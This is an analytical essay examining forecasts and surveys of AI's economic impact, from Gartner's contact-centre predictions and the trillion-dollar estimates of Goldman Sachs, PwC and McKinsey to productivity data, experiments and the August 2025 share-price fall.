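Gartner's surveys of service leaders are a better guide to how common staff cuts are, although the leaders are not a random sample of the world's contact centres. In an October 2025 survey of 321 leaders, 20 percent had reduced human agents because of AI, and 55 percent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers (Gartner, 2025). The share reporting cuts was almost the same in the 2026 survey, at 21 percent, even though AI budgets had risen sharply in the meantime.

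The choice of headline also affects how the autumn 2025 survey reads. On 27 April 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that 31 percent of service leaders had carried out or were planning AI-driven layoffs through the first quarter of 2027. The next day, Gartner (2026) published the same findings with a headline saying that 85 percent were expanding human agents' responsibilities "despite expectations of mass AI layoffs". Both versions include both figures. The survey also found that 63 percent of leaders were reducing headcount through attrition, meaning that they did not replace people who left. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent who had cut staff because of AI, unless many leaders did not count attrition as a cut or attributed it to something other than AI.

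Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that just 4 percent of leaders in the 275-person survey had achieved the return they expected. In Gartner's separate survey of 1,303 leaders, 24 percent of those in service demonstrated positive returns across their AI projects. The two results are compatible because a project can have a positive return that is still lower than expected. For the same reason, the 4 percent figure does not imply a 96 percent failure rate.

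### Cancelled cuts and rehired workers

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organizations that expected to significantly reduce their service workforce would abandon those plans by 2027. It also reported a poll of 163 service leaders, 95 percent of whom planned to retain human agents. The poll is weak support for the prediction, since a company can retain human agents and still lay off most of them.

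Reporters described the forecast as already happening and applied it to all enterprises. The headline of ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* included the words "half of enterprises are now backtracking". The forecast covered only organizations that had expected large cuts. If those were the 31 percent that had made or planned layoffs by autumn 2025, half of them would be about 15 percent of enterprises.

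A proper test would follow the same companies from plan to outcome. The closest substitute is to compare the 31 percent that planned layoffs with the 20 percent of leaders who reported forced reductions in the 2026 survey. The gap suggests that perhaps a third of the planned layoffs had not happened by that summer. But the questions were different, some plans ran until March 2027, and nobody asked whether companies that had not made their planned layoffs had dropped the plans or were running late. "By 2027" could also mean by the start of that year, which is only four weeks away.

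The rehiring forecast of February 2026 looks more likely to come true, but mostly because it is easy to fulfill. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In the summer survey, 7 percent of all leaders had rehired after earlier reductions and another 11 percent planned to. If all of the rehirers were among the 21 percent that had cut staff because of AI, a third of that group had already rehired. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross called the results early support for the prediction, but some of the earlier reductions may have had nothing to do with AI, and the published results do not include job titles.

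The February forecast also gives no baseline for ordinary rehiring. Contact centres lose and replace staff all the time, so a company that cut 50 people and still runs a contact centre is likely to be hiring again within two years, whether or not its AI works. The forecast counts a company that rehires one person the same as one that rehires everyone it dismissed. A forecast of how much of the cut companies will undo would be more useful. Gartner (2026) came closer to that in October, predicting that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 percent of the employees, across all departments, whom they had dismissed and replaced with AI.

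### Whether both kinds of forecast can be right

Gartner (2025) predicted that agentic AI would resolve 80 percent of common service issues without a human by 2029. Three months later, it predicted that companies would abandon their staff cuts. The two predictions could easily seem contradictory, especially after Allwork.Space's *AI Set To Replace Millions Of Customer Service Jobs By 2029* (2025) presented the first as a forecast about jobs, though Gartner's release gave no number of jobs.

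Both can be right, because common issues are usually the quick ones. If a contact centre's 100 human agents spend 30 percent of their time on common issues, AI that resolves 80 percent of those issues would free 24 percent of their time, leaving enough work for 76 agents. If the number of contacts then grew by 15 percent, the centre would need 87. A company that had planned to cut 50 agents would have to abandon the plan, and one that had already cut 30 would have to hire 17, even though the AI resolved as many common issues as Gartner forecast.

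Another Gartner forecast is easier to reconcile with these. Gartner (2025) predicted in September that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. That forecast would be correct even if each company kept only one human agent.

The cost forecasts are harder to reconcile. In March 2025 Gartner expected automating common issues to cut operating costs by 30 percent. In January 2026 it predicted that each resolution by generative AI would cost more than $3 by 2030, because data centres were getting more expensive and AI vendors would stop subsidizing their prices. Patrick Quinlan, the analyst behind that forecast, said full automation would be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations" and leading ones would use AI for customer engagement rather than to cut costs. Two months later Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of service organizations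 would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff.

A company that pays $8.01 for a live contact would save about $5 each time an AI system resolved one for $3. To cut its costs by 30 percent, it would need AI to resolve 48 percent of its contacts. If AI resolved 80 percent of common issues, those issues would have to make up 60 percent of contacts, which is plausible. A company whose offshore staff already resolve issues for less than $3 would pay more for every contact it automated. Gartner did not say which kind of company its 30 percent figure referred to.

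## Productivity data and the forecasts of trillions in value

Consultancies and banks have forecast much larger gains for the whole economy than the $80 billion that Gartner expected contact centres to save in 2026. The accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030. McKinsey valued generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected it to raise world output by 7 percent. The three estimates measure different things. PwC's and Goldman Sachs's also cover different periods, and McKinsey's annual figure is not tied to any period.

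### From minutes saved to trillions of dollars

Economists usually build such estimates from tasks, the time AI could save on each, and the wages of the people who do them. Take an insurer whose 200 claims clerks earn $50,000 a year each and spend 30 percent of their time writing letters. If AI halves the time a letter takes, it frees 15 percent of their working time, which costs the insurer $1.5 million a year in wages. That is the potential value. What the insurer actually gains depends on several later steps, with invented numbers here:

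| Step | Value left per year |
|---|---|
| AI could halve every clerk's writing time | $1.5 million |
| Only 40 percent of the clerks use it | $600,000 |
| Half of the freed time goes into other useful work | $300,000 |
| The software and the checking cost $100,000 | $200,000 |

An estimate of the first line, summed over every occupation and country, easily reaches trillions. It may be a sound estimate of what the technology could do, but the insurer's profit depends on the last line, which is 13 percent of the first. The first line also has no date, since it would be equally true in 2026 and 2040.

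Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs explained their version of this calculation in unusual detail in a research note of 26 March 2023. They started from O*NET, a US database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations, and judged that generative AI could automate 13 of its 39 types of work activity. They assumed AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building, but not level 6 tasks, such as analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals. They left out physical and outdoor jobs and concluded that AI could do about a quarter of the work in the United States and 18 percent worldwide.

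The economists then used these task estimates to forecast productivity growth. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which made up 7 percent of US employment, and that most of these people would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. They assumed that another 63 percent of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive. They based the size of that gain on five studies of companies that had adopted AI, which found a median of 2.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI, and companies that adopt new technology early may have been growing faster anyway.

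Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 1.5 points for ten years. The gain fell to 0.3 points if the AI was weaker and rose to 2.9 if it was much stronger. Spreading the same gains over 20 years halved the yearly figure. They expected the ten years to begin only when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, because productivity had taken off at about that point with the electric motor and the personal computer. They considered the size and timing of the gains so uncertain that they left them out of the bank's baseline forecasts.

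Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI would raise world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, which is just under 0.7 percent a year. But the same page says world productivity growth would rise by 1.4 points a year, which would compound to about 15 percent over a decade. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* probably explains the gap. It says the productivity gains, taken at face value, could raise world output by as much as 15 percent, but the bank's forecasts already assume some technological progress, and productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop. The 7 percent therefore seems to leave out a large amount of growth that would have happened anyway or that AI would merely replace.

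### PwC's prize for 2030

PwC's figure is for a specific year, 2030, so it looks easier to check. It first appeared in June 2017, and PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. PwC assumed that world output would grow from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without further AI, and estimated that AI could make 2030 output up to 14 percent higher. An increase of 14 percent would raise average growth from about 3 percent a year to about 4 percent.

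Only $6.6 trillion of the $15.7 trillion comes from higher productivity. The other $9.1 trillion comes from consumers buying more because AI makes products better, more varied and more personal. To estimate the second figure, PwC and the German research organization Fraunhofer collected around 300 uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how much time it would save the customer. PwC then converted the scores into inputs for a model of the world economy. The conversion is the weakest step, and PwC acknowledged that it had little quantitative research to base the quality scores on.

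PwC tested how much its result depended on three assumptions. If the adoption it expected by 2030 took until 2040, the gain in 2030 would be $11.2 trillion. Later but faster adoption gave $14.2 trillion, and a smaller benefit from product quality gave $15.2 trillion. None of these tests reduced the assumed effect of AI on a company's productivity, so the range of $11.2 trillion to $15.7 trillion understates the uncertainty.

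Nobody will be able to check PwC's estimate in 2030, because it compares a world with new AI to an imaginary world without it. PwC warns that wars, trade policy and financial crises could hide the difference. If world output in 2030 is $114 trillion in 2016 prices, AI might have added nothing, or it might have added $15.7 trillion while other events reduced output by the same amount. The estimate is also "up to" $15.7 trillion, so any smaller gain would be consistent with it. PwC describes the result as the potential "size of the economic prize".

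In its technical report, PwC expected AI's productivity gains in North America to grow quickly and peak around 2025. It put them at 6.7 percent of output in 2030, so they should have been at least that large in 2025. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US labour productivity growth at 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent a year since 2022. If AI had caused the entire acceleration, three years of it would have added about 3.3 percent by 2025, half of what PwC expected.

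### McKinsey's value and McKinsey's profits

McKinsey estimated in its June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, that 63 uses of the technology, such as writing marketing copy or helping customer service staff, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in value each year. A month later, two of its consultants, Chui and Yee (2023), described the same range as "global corporate profits" in *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, a headline that used only the top of the range. The National (2023), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, also reported the amount as profits that October.

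Value and profit can differ greatly. If every accounting firm in a city learns to prepare a tax return in half the time, some will cut their fees to win clients and the others will have to follow. The clients then get most of the benefit, and the firms may earn no more than before. The new wording therefore turned the estimate into a much stronger claim, and this time McKinsey's own staff made the change.

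The range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year is a one-time rise in the level of yearly output, not an amount by which output grows every year. World output was roughly $100 trillion in 2023, going by Goldman's figures, so the rise would be 2.6 to 4.4 percent. If that took ten years, growth would be about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher each year. Chui and Yee give no year by which companies would achieve it, so the estimate can't be checked against a deadline.

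### Acemoglu's much smaller number

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got a far smaller answer. His formula multiplies the share of economic activity that AI takes over or assists by the average cost saving on it. He took about 20 percent of US work to be exposed to AI, assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, and put the saving at about 14 percent of those tasks' total cost. Multiplying the three (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

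Acemoglu measures total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, while Goldman measures output per hour. Even so, Goldman's 1.5 points a year adds up to about 16 percent over ten years, more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure. They disagree mainly about how much work companies will hand to AI and how soon. Acemoglu's three inputs imply that AI affects less than 5 percent of work within ten years, while Hatzius and colleagues expect AI to do a quarter of it once adoption is widespread.

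His 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, software that recognises images, which companies often pay a lot to adapt. A chatbot subscription costs much less to start, so the share may be too low for office work. Running costs are also falling. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. A task that was too expensive to automate in 2024 may therefore be cheap by 2027.

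Acemoglu defended the low estimate by arguing that the early evidence came from easy tasks with a clear measure of success, such as drafting a letter. He expected smaller savings on harder tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough. He also did not expect AI to speed up science enough to matter within ten years. That assumption has held up poorly. Carollo and colleagues report that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and their examples include the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

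In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu by keeping his formula and replacing his inputs with other published estimates. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The median is close to the yearly equivalent of Goldman's 7 percent, though Goldman's forecast is global. The range is more informative than the median because it shows that reasonable inputs can produce almost any forecast in the published debate.

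### What the national accounts can show

US labor productivity, measured as output per hour, rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 in businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues put the recent average at 1.5 percent, so the boom they described would bring growth to about 3 percent. The latest figure is higher than in the 2010s but well below 3 percent.

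The recent pickup in productivity is not clearly due to AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the overall change.

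Output per hour can rise for reasons other than useful AI. When demand is strong, companies get more out of the staff and machines they already have. To remove that effect, the San Francisco Fed publishes a version of total factor productivity adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and machines. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no lift from AI in that series.

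The AI building boom further complicates the statistics. When a cloud company fills a warehouse with servers and rents them out, national output rises, and output per hour rises too because few people work there. Both would rise even if the customers got nothing useful from the AI they ran. Buying the servers adds much less to output than their price suggests, because the national accounts count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import. 方 (2026), in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* ("Goldman estimates AI spending lifts US GDP by only about 0.1 percentage points, with the benefit likely to slow in 2027"), reports that US companies spend about $600 billion a year on AI equipment and buildings. Goldman estimates that this has raised growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, mainly because so much of the money goes to imported chips and servers.

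Goldman did not foresee the size of that spending. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues wrote that US investment in AI could approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030 if it grew as fast as software investment did in the 1990s. The bank now expects the capital spending of the largest cloud companies alone to peak at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the last quarter of 2026. The two measures differ, but spending is clearly years ahead of the 2023 scenario, while the productivity gains have not yet appeared.

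The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the current mixed signals in the data with those of the early 1990s, before productivity took off, and finds reason for cautious optimism. Syverson (2026) considers AI a plausible general purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and such technologies have sped up productivity growth in the past.

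The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to refute. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that earlier booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, a forecaster could blame slow adoption for missing gains until 2042. Forecasters also need to explain the lag, for example by arguing that companies have to reorganise their work first, and researchers can look for signs of that now. The Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed public indicators meant to show whether AI's effects are still mostly investment or have started to reach the labour market and productivity.

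### Adding up the time that workers save

Another way to estimate the effect is to ask workers how much time AI saves them and add up the answers. Researchers working with the St. Louis Fed did this and estimated that generative AI had raised US productivity by 1.1 percent by late 2024, relative to 2022. Productivity grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, or about 3.9 percent over the two years. If the estimate is right, AI accounted for more than a quarter of that growth, which is a lot for a two-year-old technology. Fortune (2026) called the gain modest, but it compared the two-year gain with growth in each single year.

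It would also mean that AI had already contributed more in two years than Acemoglu expected in ten. The conflict with Carollo and colleagues' finding most likely arises because workers do not put all the time they save to productive use. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume they do. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour reading the news, a survey of time saved records a gain that does not appear in the national accounts.

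### What controlled experiments found

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets the AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and short reports, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work about 18 percent higher.

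In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Different groups got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. Among more than 5,000 workers, those with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced gained most, while the most experienced gained little. The company did not assign the tool at random, but the study covers months of ordinary work instead of one exercise.

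A third study found the opposite. In early 2025, METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The study was small, and the AI tools of early 2025 are now far out of date. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

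METR's most useful finding for interpreting surveys is the gap between what the programmers believed and what it measured. If skilled people can misjudge how AI affects their own work by almost 40 percentage points, the St. Louis estimate and executives' reports of productivity gains need a wide margin of error. People may now either overestimate or underestimate the gains, because the tools have improved and expectations have risen with them.

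Large time savings on one task amount to much smaller savings across the whole economy. If writing takes up a fifth of someone's working hours, cutting writing time by 40 percent frees 8 percent of those hours. By Allen's count, about 12 percent of American workers used generative AI daily in late 2025. If all of them saved 8 percent of their hours and nobody else saved any, the total would be about 1 percent of all working time.

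Time saved on a task may also never reach a company's profits. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the client's comments. The time saved in writing may go into checking or an unnecessary second draft. When the gain is real, it may go to employees as a lighter workload, to customers if competition forces the company to pass it on, or to the software supplier if it raises its prices.

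Slok's argument that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry relies on company accounts. Profit margins have risen at the Magnificent 7, the largest US technology companies, and stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. For the reasons above, flat margins do not rule out higher productivity. Slok's other finding, that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is also flat at the 493, is stronger evidence, since useful AI ought to let the same staff produce and sell more. Jan Hatzius of Goldman still expects AI investment to "ultimately pay off" in productivity and profits.

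### Why 74 percent and 3 percent can both be right

Surveys of executives have produced very different figures for returns on AI. In *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), the Wharton business school and the research firm GBK Collective reported that 74 percent of about 800 senior leaders at large American companies were seeing positive returns from generative AI. That same autumn, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that 39 percent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI. McKinsey classed about 6 percent as "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant. A year later Gartner announced that 3 percent of organizations had met their goals.

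A hypothetical company makes an operating profit of $100 million a year. It spent $1 million on AI last year and saved $1.2 million as a result, but it had hoped to save $3 million.

| Question | Survey result | This company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the return positive? | Wharton: 74% yes | Yes, 20 percent |
| Has AI had any effect on operating profit? | McKinsey, 2025: 39% yes | Yes, but only 0.2 percent, which is easy to miss |
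| Does AI account for at least 5 percent of operating profit, with significant value? | McKinsey, 2025: 6% yes | No |
| Has the company met its goals for productivity and savings? | Gartner: 3% yes | No |

The same company would count as a success in the first survey and a disappointment in the last. The results could be 71 points apart without anyone having lied. The wording may not explain the entire gap, because the surveys also covered different groups and different kinds of AI.

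The 3 percent figure depends on the goals that companies set, which may be unrealistic. In answer to a similar Gartner question, 4 percent of customer service leaders reported achieving the return they expected. A service department that read Gartner's forecast of a 30 percent cut in operating costs might well adopt that as its target, save 10 percent, and report failure. Optimistic forecasts can therefore contribute to the disappointment that later surveys measure.

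Gartner presented the 3 percent figure at a conference for human resources leaders in Orlando, according to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), and the claim changed within days. Moore (2026) wrote in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that 3 percent had hit their productivity and savings goals. Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026) refers in its summary to "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, but according to its headline, just 3 percent of companies have "recorded cost savings with AI". A company that wanted to save $3 million and saved $2.9 million would have missed its goal, but under the headline's wording it would have saved nothing. Blake's headline, *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (2026), changed the goals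 to returns on investment, which also depend on what the company spent.

Blake also reports from McKinsey's August 2026 survey that 80 percent of individuals had become more productive with AI, while high performers were still 6 percent of companies. The article describes high performers as companies that fundamentally redesigned their workflows, whereas McKinsey's 2025 edition defined them by profit and found that redesigning workflows was more common among them. Blake's definition of success includes following the advice that consultants sell, so a reader can't tell from it whether the advice helps.

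In October 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that 44 percent of chief executives struggle to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders. A company with good returns might still struggle to demonstrate them, especially if the savings are spread thinly over many departments. A confident chief executive with poor records, however, may not find it a struggle. Some organizations in Gartner's survey earlier that year did not know what they had spent on AI, so they could not calculate a return.

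Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected employment and productivity over the previous three years, rather than whether it had met goals or produced returns. More than 80 percent of firms reported no effect. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. This forecast has advantages over the consultancies' estimates because it comes from the people who will make the decisions, covers a short period, and will be easy to check by asking the same firms again.

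### How the forecasts stand

| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PwC: up to $15.7 trillion more world output in 2030 | About 1 point, 2016–2030 | Total untestable; North American timetable off course |
| McKinsey, 2023: $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | 0.3–0.4 points if it took ten years | Untestable, because it has no date |
| Goldman, March 2023: 7 percent of world output | Just under 0.7 points for ten years | Too early, with an unclear starting date |
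| Goldman, October 2023: little effect on US growth before 2027 | No more than 0.1 points at first, 0.4 by 2034 | On course, going by the national accounts |
| Acemoglu, 2024: about 0.7 percent in ten years | Less than 0.1 points | Consistent with the national accounts, but early |

Goldman's March 2023 estimate is hard to grade because it applies only once half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The Census Bureau's adoption rate for AI of all kinds is about half that level, while most surveys of large companies passed it long ago. The forecast could be late or not yet due, depending on which rate is used. Some of its assumptions have also changed. Joseph Briggs, who led the original work, now expects AI to displace about 9 percent of workers instead of 7 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In the 2023 model, more displacement meant faster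 productivity growth.

The bank's October 2023 forecast deserves the most credit because it predicted, with numbers and dates, that a much-hyped technology would have almost no measurable effect for three years. A year after the first forecast, Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* quoted Briggs as still expecting a wait before AI became part of regular work. The bank's forecast of an extra 0.4 points of growth by 2034 is far less famous than its figures of 7 percent and $7 trillion.

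Goldman's forecast will become harder to grade in 2027, when the bank expects the US effect to become measurable. A gain of, say, 0.2 points would be invisible in productivity data that move by a point or more from one year to the next. Grading the forecast would therefore require estimates of AI's share, and the St. Louis method already put the effect at about 0.5 points a year by late 2024, five times what Goldman expected. Unless the bank specifies a measure in advance, it could claim success in 2027 from the same data that critics use to argue that the gains came three years early or have not come at all.

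## Effects on share prices, company budgets and government policy

A figure can influence decisions even if it is wrong or impossible to check. Many people attribute a fall in share prices in August 2025 to the claim that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail. People also often claim that analysts' figures influence company budgets or national strategies, but this is harder to test because many people shape those budgets and strategies.

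### The week of 18 August 2025

Estrada's story is time-stamped 6:54 a.m. in New York on Monday 18 August, more than two and a half hours before the stock exchange opened. *Weekly Wrap* (2025), a market summary from Briefing.com, describes sideways trading that day with few headlines, and technology shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.1 percent. This suggests the claim did not alarm investors at once, since AI shares should otherwise have dropped that morning.

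The table combines that summary with closing figures from Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 8/22/2025* (2025) and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 8/20/2025* (2025). The Nasdaq Composite index is weighted towards technology.

| Day | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18 | Flat | Flat | Little company news |
| Tuesday 19 | −0.6% | −1.5% | Home Depot's results; SoftBank puts $2 billion into the chipmaker Intel |
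| Wednesday 20 | −0.2% | −0.7% | Target's results and new chief executive; Intel reported to be seeking investors at a discount |
| Thursday 21 | −0.4% | −0.3% | Walmart's first earnings miss since 2022; Federal Reserve officials play down a rate cut |
| Friday 22 | +1.5% | +1.9% | Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hints at a rate cut |
| Whole week | +0.3% | −0.6% | |

The Nasdaq fell about 523 points, or 2.4 percent, between the previous Friday and Thursday's close. On Friday it regained 396 points, about three-quarters of the loss.

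The slide also began before the headline. Technology companies led the market down from its record on Friday 15 August, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 8/15/2025* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported on 21 August that Palantir, a data analysis company whose shares were among the year's most popular AI stocks, had lost more than 17 percent over six trading sessions, which puts the start of its fall around 13 August. During that fall Citron Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report calling Palantir overvalued. Late in the week before the headline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the enthusiasm for AI with the dotcom bubble, according to another story in Fortune (2025).

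Tuesday was the worst day. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 3.5 percent and Palantir more than 9 percent. Yet over 350 S&P 500 companies rose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Led Tech Slide Cracks Summer Calm in Stocks* (2025). Investors were selling a small group of expensive shares and buying property companies, utilities and food producers, which *Weekly Wrap* described as a sign of caution before Powell's speech.

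Journalists disagreed about the cause of the sell-off. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the MIT report appeared to have sparked it "in part". Tairov, in *The Nasdaq 100 has one of its worst one-day drops since April*, quoted an unnamed trader close to a large technology fund who told the Financial Times, "This story scares people". An equities head at the bank UBS called the study one possible contributor in IMPO's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply*. The Associated Press' *Wall Street falls further from its records* (2025) attributed Tuesday's fall to high prices and growing bets against Palantir, and did not mention the study.

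The trader's remark is the best evidence of an effect, because it comes from someone close to the selling. The quiet Monday doesn't rule out an effect, since a newsletter for finance chiefs may take a day to reach people who trade shares. But Wiblin overstates the effect in calling the figure a myth that "moved global markets". The figure probably gave some investors a reason to sell shares they already thought expensive. Kahn made a similar argument that week, writing that investors were "actively looking for reasons to bail".

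### Why an event study can't settle it

Economists normally measure the effect of news on share prices with an event study. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that if investors are rational, prices will reflect an event immediately, so the price change around the event measures its effect on the value of firms. The difficulty is estimating how the price would have changed without the event.

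McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out the usual procedure. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading, such as the period from 250 to 50 days before the event, and estimates how each share normally moves with the market:

R = α + β × M + ε

In the model R = α + βM + ε, R is a share's return on a given day and M is the market's. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, α is the share's average return when the market's return is zero, and ε is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain. The researcher subtracts the predicted return, α + βM, from the actual return on the day of the event to get the "abnormal return". Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average the totals across many firms to estimate the event's effect.

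Suppose Nvidia's β is 2 and its α is zero. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell 0.6 percent, so the model predicts a fall of 1.2 percent for Nvidia. The stock actually fell 3.5 percent, an abnormal return of −2.3 percent. But Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500 and helped pull it down. An equal-weighted version of the index rose 0.4 percent that day. If Nvidia's β against that index were also 2, the abnormal return would be −4.3 percent, nearly twice as large.

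Even a perfectly measured abnormal return would show only that something unusual happened to Nvidia. Attributing it to the MIT report requires three assumptions, which McWilliams and Siegel list: the market takes in news quickly, the news was a surprise, and nothing else relevant happened during the period. The last, which they consider "perhaps the most critical", fails here because Altman's remark, the attack on Palantir and the worry about high prices were all relevant to the same few companies. So was a Financial Times story, which Kahn summarized, that China was telling its technology firms to stop ordering some Nvidia chips.

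Studying many events can reduce some of the effect of this overlap. In a study of 100 product recalls on different dates, one company's good quarterly results and another's lawsuit will tend to cancel out. The 95 percent headline appeared only once, so this averaging is not possible. Adding Broadcom and AMD to the sample does not help, because they were exposed to the same news on the same day. Averaging also fails if other news systematically accompanies the event. *A Note on Event Studies in Finance and Management Research* (de Jong and Naumovska, 2016) repeated two well-known studies of what happens to share prices when companies change their names, and showed that other news accompanying the name changes affected the results.

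*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a better design to study the effects of AI news. It sorts American companies by how closely their shares had followed AI shares over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the top and bottom groups around major model releases. The most exposed companies did better. One of the releases, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is dated 21 August 2025, the same week as the MIT headline, which makes the effect of either event harder to measure.

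*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares companies by business model around AI news in early 2026. Around one such event, on 24 February, shares in firms that earn money from maintaining old software did about 2.6 percentage points worse than others. The result is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same idea allows a crude check on the fall in AI shares in August 2025. If investors had feared that companies were getting nothing from generative AI, shares in firms that sell AI tools to offices should have fallen most. Palantir fits, but Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to millions of office workers, fell only 1.4 percent on the Tuesday, while the chipmaker AMD fell 5.4 percent. This is weak evidence because Microsoft has many other businesses that support its share price, but it fits a retreat from expensive AI shares slightly better than doubts about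 corporate pilots.

### The rewards of fashionable technology

Effects on company budgets are harder to date and measure than effects on share prices. The most useful evidence on budgets comes from research on earlier technologies that went in and out of favour. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) applies a theory from management research that defines a fashion as a fairly short-lived belief that a certain technique represents progress. It finds waves of such fashions in information technology among both researchers and practitioners. In another article, Wang, of the University of Maryland, argues that a technology's popularity in public discussion makes organizations more likely to adopt it. Analysts' forecasts are part of that discussion.

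In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (2010), Wang studied what companies gained from following such fashions. The sample was 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared on Fortune's list of most admired companies and had reported their budgets for eight technologies that were fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and knowledge management. Wang also counted how often the press mentioned each company in articles about a technology whose popularity was rising.

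Companies whose names appeared more often in such articles did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term. The reputation effect held even for companies that had not invested in the technology. A 1 percent increase in mentions was associated with a 0.52 percent higher reputation score the following year, so a 10 percent increase would correspond to a rise from 6 to about 6.3.

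Companies that did invest also gained in reputation and executive pay. Their performance fell in the short term but improved in the long term, which shows that following a fashion can be sensible. If AI investment follows the same pattern, a survey taken a year or two after a wave of investment would record the decline and miss the recovery.

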